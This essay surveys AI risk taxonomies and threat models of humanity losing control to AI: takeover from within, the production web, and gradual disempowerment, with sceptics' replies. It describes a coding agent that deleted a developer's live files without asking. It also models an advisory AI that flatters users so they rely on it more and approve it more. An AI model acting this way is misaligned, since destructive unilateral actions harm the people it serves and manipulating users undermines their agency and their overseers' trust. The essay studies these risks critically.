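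In written comments on 5.2, the experts themselves differed over who is responsible for preventing a loss of agency. One held the user primarily responsible. Another raised general-purpose AI developers to primary responsibility because they decide how much autonomy a design leaves to people. A third expected the world to neglect 5.2 for five years, which might be the only period when the worst outcomes could still be avoided.

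Splitting a subject across categories can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose that 24% of the experts had worried mainly about people and AI deciding together, and that each had named just one of subdomains 5.1, 5.2 and 7.1, in equal numbers. Each subdomain would have gained 8%, while a single category would have gained 24%, enough for second place between weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%). Saeri and colleagues describe the 24 categories as designed not to overlap, but Slattery and colleagues say that some risks span several domains.

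*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
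| AI misalignment (7.1) | 2% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% |

Of those 100 companies, 96 use AI in their operations or products, so nearly all have had to choose which decisions to leave to people. The 13 that develop general-purpose AI did little better on misalignment, with two acknowledging it, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. Overall, the risks that the expert panel rated most severe were no more likely than the others to appear in company documents.

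A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, so silence is weak evidence of neglect. The sample also leaves out AI developers that are not publicly listed. Even so, a company's lawyers probably find it easier to write about discrimination, which is already illegal in many places, than about a reviewer who signs off too quickly. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks. If that set were the current 24 risks, a company could complete the report without describing how its staff and AI divide decisions.

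### Describing risks by their properties

Chin describes each risk by seven properties instead of assigning it to a single category. One is the entity that causes it, which can be humans, AI or a "combination of humans and AI". Others include whether the harm involves one agent or several and whether it follows a linear path.

Chin applies these properties to six catastrophic risks, and the summary table gives none of them the combined value. It lists humans as the cause of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI as the cause of sudden loss of control. The cause is "variable" for cyberattacks, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. This appears to mean that the cause differs from case to case, not that people and AI cause the harm together. Gradual loss of control seems the obvious candidate for the combined value, because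 Chin attributes it to the deep integration of AI into society.

Other researchers start with the joint human-AI system and classify what goes wrong inside it. Ahmed and colleagues sort the problems of human-AI collaboration into six clusters, and Chiodo and colleagues similarly identify five types of failure. Schemes like these are more useful to an investigator than a single category called "human-AI interaction". They don't help a government compare joint failures with other risks, such as biological weapons, which is the purpose of the broader schemes.

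### Four cases under each scheme

The table applies the schemes' definitions to four cases: the 2010 flash crash, the claims officer who signs 200 recommendations a day, the coding agent that deleted Craig's live files, and the strike on the school in Minab. It leaves out scale because none of the four was a catastrophe in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense, and the deleted files harmed only one developer.

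| Scheme | Flash crash | Claims officer | Agent that deleted live files | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Interaction of many agents | Human error | AI's errors and bugs | Human error |
| Critch and Russell | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Type 2, bigger than expected | Type 3, worse than expected | Type 6, state weaponisation |
| Accident, misuse, structure | Structure | Accident or structure | Accident | Accident or structure |
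| MIT, causing entity | Other | Human, AI or other | AI | Human or other |
| MIT, subdomain | 7.6 | 5.1 or 5.2 | 7.1 or 7.3 (lack of capability) | 4.2 (weapons) or 5.1 |
| Chin, causing entity | Combination | Combination | AI | Combination |

Of these entries, the schemes' own designers classified only the flash crash. Critch and Russell use it as an example of Type 1. Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because trading shifted to algorithms over years even though the market fell in minutes. The classifications of the other entries are open to argument.

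The schemes are most consistent in how they classify the flash crash, because they all cover interactions between machines. But someone who thought the mutual fund company's sell order was the main cause could still call the crash a human error.

They also largely agree on the deleted files, which they attribute to the AI. The stricter test for a joint failure gave the same result. Category 7.1 applies if the agent's main fault was choosing a dangerous method without asking, and 7.3 applies if it was writing a faulty script.

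The claims officer's case is the hardest to classify. The software made the mistake, the officer signed it, and a manager set the pace. The Repository's rules require exactly one causing entity, so a coder has to pick one of these facts or choose "other" and lose the rest. None of Critch and Russell's questions concern the officer. The case is Type 2 if the software's makers expected it to have little effect on society, and Type 4 if they knew it refused valid claims and sold it widely anyway, even though the officer would behave identically in both cases.

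The schemes classify the Minab strike differently because they are based on different questions. Under Critch and Russell's tree, it is state weaponisation because a government used a system designed to help it attack people, and it would have been classified the same way if the missiles had hit a naval base. That classification suggests limits on weapons, whereas human error and overreliance suggest correcting the database and checking old targets. Preventing another Minab would require considering both, along with the missing link between the analyst's note and the main database, for which none of the schemes has a category.

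### A separate category or a property of any risk

The best argument for a separate category is that people assess the risks that a classification names. Only 7% of the documents in the Repository mention multi-agent risks, but Slattery and colleagues gave these risks their own subdomain. As a result, 272 experts had the chance to rate them, and researchers looked for them in the documents of 200 companies. A subdomain for failures of joint human-AI systems would get the same attention and bring together cases that now fall under subdomains 5.1, 5.2 and 7.1.

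People build, buy and switch on every AI system, so a loose definition of joint human-AI failure would include nearly every risk on the list. Even a strict definition would take some cases out of categories where they are useful. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, for example, recruiters followed a biased AI's recommendations. If this were classified only as a joint failure, a regulator looking for discrimination would miss it.

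Treating coupling as a property avoids this, because the hiring case can stay under discrimination with a note that a person approved each decision. It also accounts for differences in coupling within a category. Patriot and the planning of strikes on fixed sites both belong under weapons, but only the planning leaves time for checks.

Chin's distinction between linear and non-linear risks comes close to such a property, but it combines complexity and tight coupling, which Perrow kept separate. Chin calls a risk non-linear only when a system has both. Perrow's dam is tightly coupled but its failures are easy to understand, so Chin's scheme would class it as linear and suggest traditional risk management. That may be right for dams. When the agent deleted Craig's files, the path from cause to harm was also simple, but speed was most of the problem.

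One weakness of a property is that people can leave it blank. Chin offered a value for joint causes but used "variable" for four of the six risks. The property would probably need to consist of factual questions. One is whether a person had enough time to step in, and the other is how much effective authority that person had. For the claims officer, the answer to the second question is 10%, which is more useful to an inspector than "human" or "other". The first question also needs a date, because at Minab the military had years to correct the record but very little time once the assault began.

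On balance, tight coupling and unclear decision authority are better recorded as properties of an incident than as separate risk categories, as long as whoever records the incident has to fill them in. Both describe how people fail to stop a harm that already has its own category.

Choice shaping is different because there may be no other harm for the property to describe. The man whose app taught him to prefer betting videos may not have lost money, and he would say he is watching what he likes. If he has been harmed, the harm is the change in what he wants. Of the 24 subdomains, 5.2 comes closest to covering this change, but its definition concerns decisions that people hand over to AI or that AI makes for them, and he still chooses every video himself.

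## How shared control could end in catastrophe

In none of those four cases did people permanently lose control. The insurer can still lower its daily target, and the US military can still correct its database. Some AI safety researchers fear that people could lose the ability to make such corrections for good through ordinary reliance on useful systems, without any machine revolt. They call this an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, as would a lasting state in which people live comfortably but can no longer influence their future.

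### Takeover from within

In one version of the argument, a man-machine system could become dangerous before any AI was able to run it alone. Such a system is a group of people and AIs, such as a company trying to raise its share price or a state seeking power, that consistently pursues one goal. The people would supply the goals, planning and knowledge of how the world works, while the AI supplied skills beyond theirs, such as hacking or manipulating markets.

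Suppose a chief executive asks an AI for a recommendation before every major decision. In the first year she rejects three in ten, and most of those rejections turn out badly. By the fifth year she rejects one in a hundred, and the company has let go the analysts who used to prepare alternatives. She still signs off on every decision, but neither she nor her staff could make a good case for a different one. Proponents call this takeover from within, in which the people in charge become figureheads although the AI has broken no rules and seized nothing.

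Proponents place this among four situations, according to who is in charge and how many systems compete:

| | People largely in charge | AI largely in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Many rival systems** | Roughly the present | AIs take over more and more functions until institutions break down |
| **One dominant system** | One company or state rules through its AI and may impose its values for good | One misaligned AI controls the future |

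They think only the bottom-right situation is stable. Competition would push today's situation towards more AI control and more concentrated power. If many AIs were in charge and each could improve itself, the fastest would pull ahead and have nothing to gain from cooperating with slower rivals. A single dominant company or state would be taken over from within. It would also be fairly easy to train an AI to predict what the people in the system decide, and after that the system would no longer need them.

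The claim about rivals is the weakest. Economists have long pointed out that a party that is better at everything still gains from trade, because time spent on one task is time lost on another. A stronger AI might prefer to take what its rivals have, but a weaker rival that can do serious damage may deter it, as nuclear weapons let weaker states deter stronger ones. Takeover from within requires neither a single winner nor a war, so that part of the argument could hold even if the rest fails.

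### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. AI advice becomes better than the judgement of the people who receive it.
2. Competition punishes people who overrule it.
3. People lose the skill and information they would need to overrule it.
4. The AI's goals differ from theirs.
5. They can't reverse the loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. If each of the five premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each is 50% likely, it is about 3%.

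There is good evidence that AI advice can beat human judgement on narrow tasks. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who worked with an AI better than themselves did worse than the AI alone. But a chief executive's biggest decisions are rare, take years to play out and mix facts with values. An AI may forecast sales better than she does without being better placed to decide whether the company should leave a town that depends on it. The premise therefore holds only if she stops separating forecasts from values, as people who ask a chatbot to judge their partner may already have done.

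The claim that competition punishes firms for overruling their AI so far rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The argument is that companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower and pay more for staff, so others will undercut them. The best objection is that the penalty may be too small to drive cautious firms out. If two firms start out equal, and one follows its AI and grows by 8% a year while the other reviews everything and grows by 6%, the cautious firm still has 41% of their combined size after 20 years. If the bolder firm grew by 26% a year instead, the cautious one would have 3%. A government can also remove the disadvantage by requiring every firm to keep reviewers, but no one can impose such a rule on rival states.

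Evidence that people lose the skill to overrule an AI is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model that might explain both results. A person improves by doing tasks herself and gets worse at those she hands to an AI, and she delegates more whenever the AI's work looks better than hers. Skill runs from 0 to 1. With the paper's standard settings and an AI of skill 0.5, someone who starts at 0.4 and delegates 20% of her tasks eventually overtakes the AI and stops using it. If she starts by delegating 30%, she ends up delegating everything and loses the skill. With a better AI, more starting points lead to lost skill. The model isn't fitted to real people. It has only one stable outcome when the share of work delegated can't change, so an employer could prevent this loss of skill by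 fixing the share that staff do unaided.

People may also lack the information to object. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that when agents pass tasks to other agents, the person at the top can remain nominally in charge while losing any real connection to the result.

### An adviser that cultivates reliance

An AI can meet the premise about goals without wanting power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice and whose reward is the user's approval. With each message, the AI either answers as helpfully as possible or gives a slightly less useful answer that makes the user more reliant, for example by flattering them. In the model, more reliant users question the same answer less and rate it higher, so increasing their reliance now raises the AI's reward later.

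In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. The first such message raises the share of advice the person follows by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, starting with a reliance-building message gains 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which exceeds the loss. If the relationship never ended, the best strategy would be to build reliance for the first 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice about 47% of the time, and then to answer normally.

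No single message in that sequence would look dangerous, and a safety check at launch would find that the person does not yet follow any of the AI's advice. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on the AI's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

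The model has no data behind it. It also assumes that people either follow advice or ignore it, which leaves out a driver who hears "turn left", guesses there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The main objection is that developers could choose to reward something other than approval. But they would have to know the problem existed, and approval is easy to measure.

### Whether people could take control back

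A bad arrangement becomes a catastrophe when it can't be reversed, and this step has the least direct evidence. Critch and Russell offer two comparisons. People built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. Humanity could likewise come to depend on AI and find it hard to give up even after it started doing harm.

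Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it loses both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment while people can still replace the AI and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Poland's employment service is an encouraging example because it stopped using its algorithm after 2019, even though its advisers could seldom overrule it.

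A single agency's software is much easier to remove than systems on which food, payments and defence all depend. The fossil fuel comparison is closer in scale, but it shows only that reducing dependence is slow and difficult, and some countries have greatly reduced their use of coal.

### The production web

Critch and Russell describe a scenario with no human figureheads. Companies buy software to help managers run their firms, and the managers find it can do nearly all of their work. Another version of the software learns engineering and begins to improve the first. Firms that keep people in these jobs can't match their competitors' prices. Life gets better in almost every country, because goods are cheap and most workers who lose their jobs get generous payments.

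Automated companies in mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside. Its companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the web supplies people's basic needs and is using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. In the story's best ending, the web is shut down and decades of hardship follow.

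Competition drives the change at each stage, and people never agree on when to slow it down. Once the companies no longer need human workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect human life.

It is less clear why the owners would let this happen. Shareholders who get nothing from a company that trades only with machines would normally sell their shares or replace the board. The scenario works only if owners can't see what is happening or are content with rising share prices, and boards have lost the power to intervene. It therefore depends on something like a takeover from within at thousands of companies.

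### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so there is a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

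A cup of coffee, for example, reaches the customer because thousands of people work to supply it, and the customer can pay because other people need her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did nearly all the work, both shares could fall, and people could lose influence over what the economy produces.

A similar change could affect governments. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this to states such as Saudi Arabia that live mainly on oil. The comparison has limits. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it had a working democracy before it found any, so established institutions may survive this kind of revenue.

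Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Neither requires AIs to seek power together, which is the main difference from most accounts of AI takeover.

| | Takeover from within | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
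|---|---|---|---|
| **Who loses control** | The leaders of a company or state | Societies that depend on automated companies | People generally, as workers, voters and consumers |
| **What drives it** | Reliance on better advice | Automated companies' preference for trading with one another | AI that does people's jobs better or more cheaply |
| **What people keep for a time** | Their titles | Cheap goods | In the milder version, their wealth |

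Sharma and colleagues connect this account to the present. They expect people to compete with teams of people and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. Suppose one office's staff send out whatever their AI assistant drafts, while another's rewrite the drafts to say what they think. If the first office wins the contracts, more of the world's work will reflect drafts that nobody quite meant, even though people hold every job.

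### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The decisive hypothesis is that it would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing resources to pursue a goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms would gradually weaken society until a triggering event caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. The trigger could be small. For example, a power failure that a healthy country would repair in a week might be disastrous for one whose citizens distrust official announcements and whose hospitals can't work without software.

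This resembles Perrow's accidents, in which small failures combine, except that the weakening takes years and only the collapse is fast. Automatic limits like the futures market's pause might interrupt the collapse, but they would not prevent the weakening that leads to it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another worse, and together they will be bad enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. Bales assumes a world in which many governments and companies share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless goals. Many people would expect to be safe under roughly these conditions. Bales aims only to show that the threat deserves study, and deliberately leaves aside the ways AI might help, such as by improving defence against cyberattacks.

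Gradual disempowerment is different again, because it doesn't require a collapse. A country could go through relative disempowerment while incomes rose and nothing visibly went wrong. Governments have a clearer task under Kasirzadeh's account, which is to keep spare capacity so that a shock stays small, but spare capacity wouldn't help people who were losing influence in good times.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

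Tom Davidson argues in detail against this account in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He argues that people who lose their wages needn't lose their income, because they own the capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax what AI earns. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If AI did all the work and tripled the size of the US economy, a 20% tax on its entire output, shared out, would pay people as much in total as wages do now.

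In the discussion below the notes, Kulveit replied that this plan depends on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the tax. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant pointed out that people with jobs can recover from losing their savings, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That seems right, and it makes the state's loyalty more important than Davidson allows, though it doesn't show that the state would turn against its citizens.

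Davidson also doubts that the people at the top could lose control if AI did what they wanted. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and they would have truthful, extremely capable AI advisers to warn them and help them make deals. Kulveit thinks this is wrong about how large institutions work, since the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI that faithfully served such an institution could reduce its human head's role to signing documents.

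Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. The example therefore supports both sides. Formal and effective authority can separate for centuries, but in this case the people who stood to lose from the separation noticed and fought it.

Sceptics can also argue that people who use AI to watch AI may keep more control than people who watch alone. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But this helps only to the extent that the overseer doesn't share the faults of the AI it oversees, and someone still has to decide what it should look for.

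Humanity has handed decisions to experts and bureaucracies for centuries without permanently losing control of them. A patient who trusts a surgeon, or a parliament that leaves interest rates to a central bank, gives up much effective authority but can take it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because those institutions consist of people. Officials live under the rules they write, and they can leak documents, resign or refuse an order. An AI workforce might do none of these things. The difference is real, but some designers might build in a duty to refuse, and human bureaucracies have also carried out terrible orders.

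Davidson's last general point is that a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond. The essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that people often assume another part of society will solve the problem. Asked about the economy, they say the state will regulate it, and asked about the state, they say culture will keep it honest. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI reduces the need for people in the economy, the state and culture at once. This is a fair criticism of anyone who leaves the remedy to another field. It doesn't prove that the three systems would fail together, since a state that works well can also repair an economy.

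Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and few want an AI that tells them what they are losing. To stay competitive, each user relies on AIs that give them a small benefit and divert over 99% of resources to the AIs' own ends. He still guesses that if AI does what its users want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

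Much of the disagreement is about whose wishes an AI would follow. If each person had an AI adviser loyal to them, a chief executive could ask whether she was becoming a figurehead and get an honest answer. But an AI that served the company might reasonably conclude that the company would do better without her judgement.

### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious resistance. In their accounts, each loss only leads to further losses. But people have organised against disruptive technology before, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the screenwriters whose 2023 strike sought limits on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments, which makes a "global and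 permanent" loss of control less likely.

The Luddites lost, however, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. Gradual disempowerment describes a world in which employers no longer need workers. People would have to resist early, while their work is still valuable, or rely on votes and protests instead. Jedlička's account includes the possibility of violent conflict between people who live off AI and people it has displaced. The expectation of powerful AI could cause that conflict before the AI arrived. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

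### What would count as evidence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition and that people might not notice it until they had already ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want researchers to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger, and to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces people.

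*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It combines how much culture people produce, how much they oversee what recommendation systems select, how much of their social time they spend with other people instead of AI, and whether AI-made culture is as varied as human-made culture. The oversight measure counts a decision only if a person has the authority to override the algorithm and override rates stay above a minimum, which the third insurer's random reversals would meet.

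Sharma and colleagues' conversation data are the closest thing to a measurement so far, and they can't show whether people who rely on Claude lose influence over anything beyond the conversation. Economic growth is a poor guide as well, because both the production web and relative disempowerment begin with rising prosperity. More specific observations would be needed for each premise:

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
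|---|---|---|
| Better advice | Years later, leaders who overruled AI on major decisions have done worse than those who followed it | They have done as well or better |
| Competition | Firms that keep reviewers with real power steadily lose customers to firms that don't | They keep their customers, or customers pay more for the review |
| Lost skill and information | Organisations that switch off their AI for a week do worse each year | Staff cope, or recover quickly with practice |
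| Different goals | Over long relationships, advice drifts towards whatever keeps people using the system | Advice stays as good when users stop checking it |
| No way back | Governments try to withdraw a harmful system and repeatedly fail | They keep succeeding as systems become more central |

A switch-off test would be the easiest to start now, because it doesn't require agreement on what influence means. A hospital or tax office could run one each year and publish how much of its essential work got done without AI. A single bad result would show only that the organisation depends on AI, as it does on electricity. The argument would gain support if results worsened year after year while managers kept postponing the next test because the organisation could no longer cope with the disruption.
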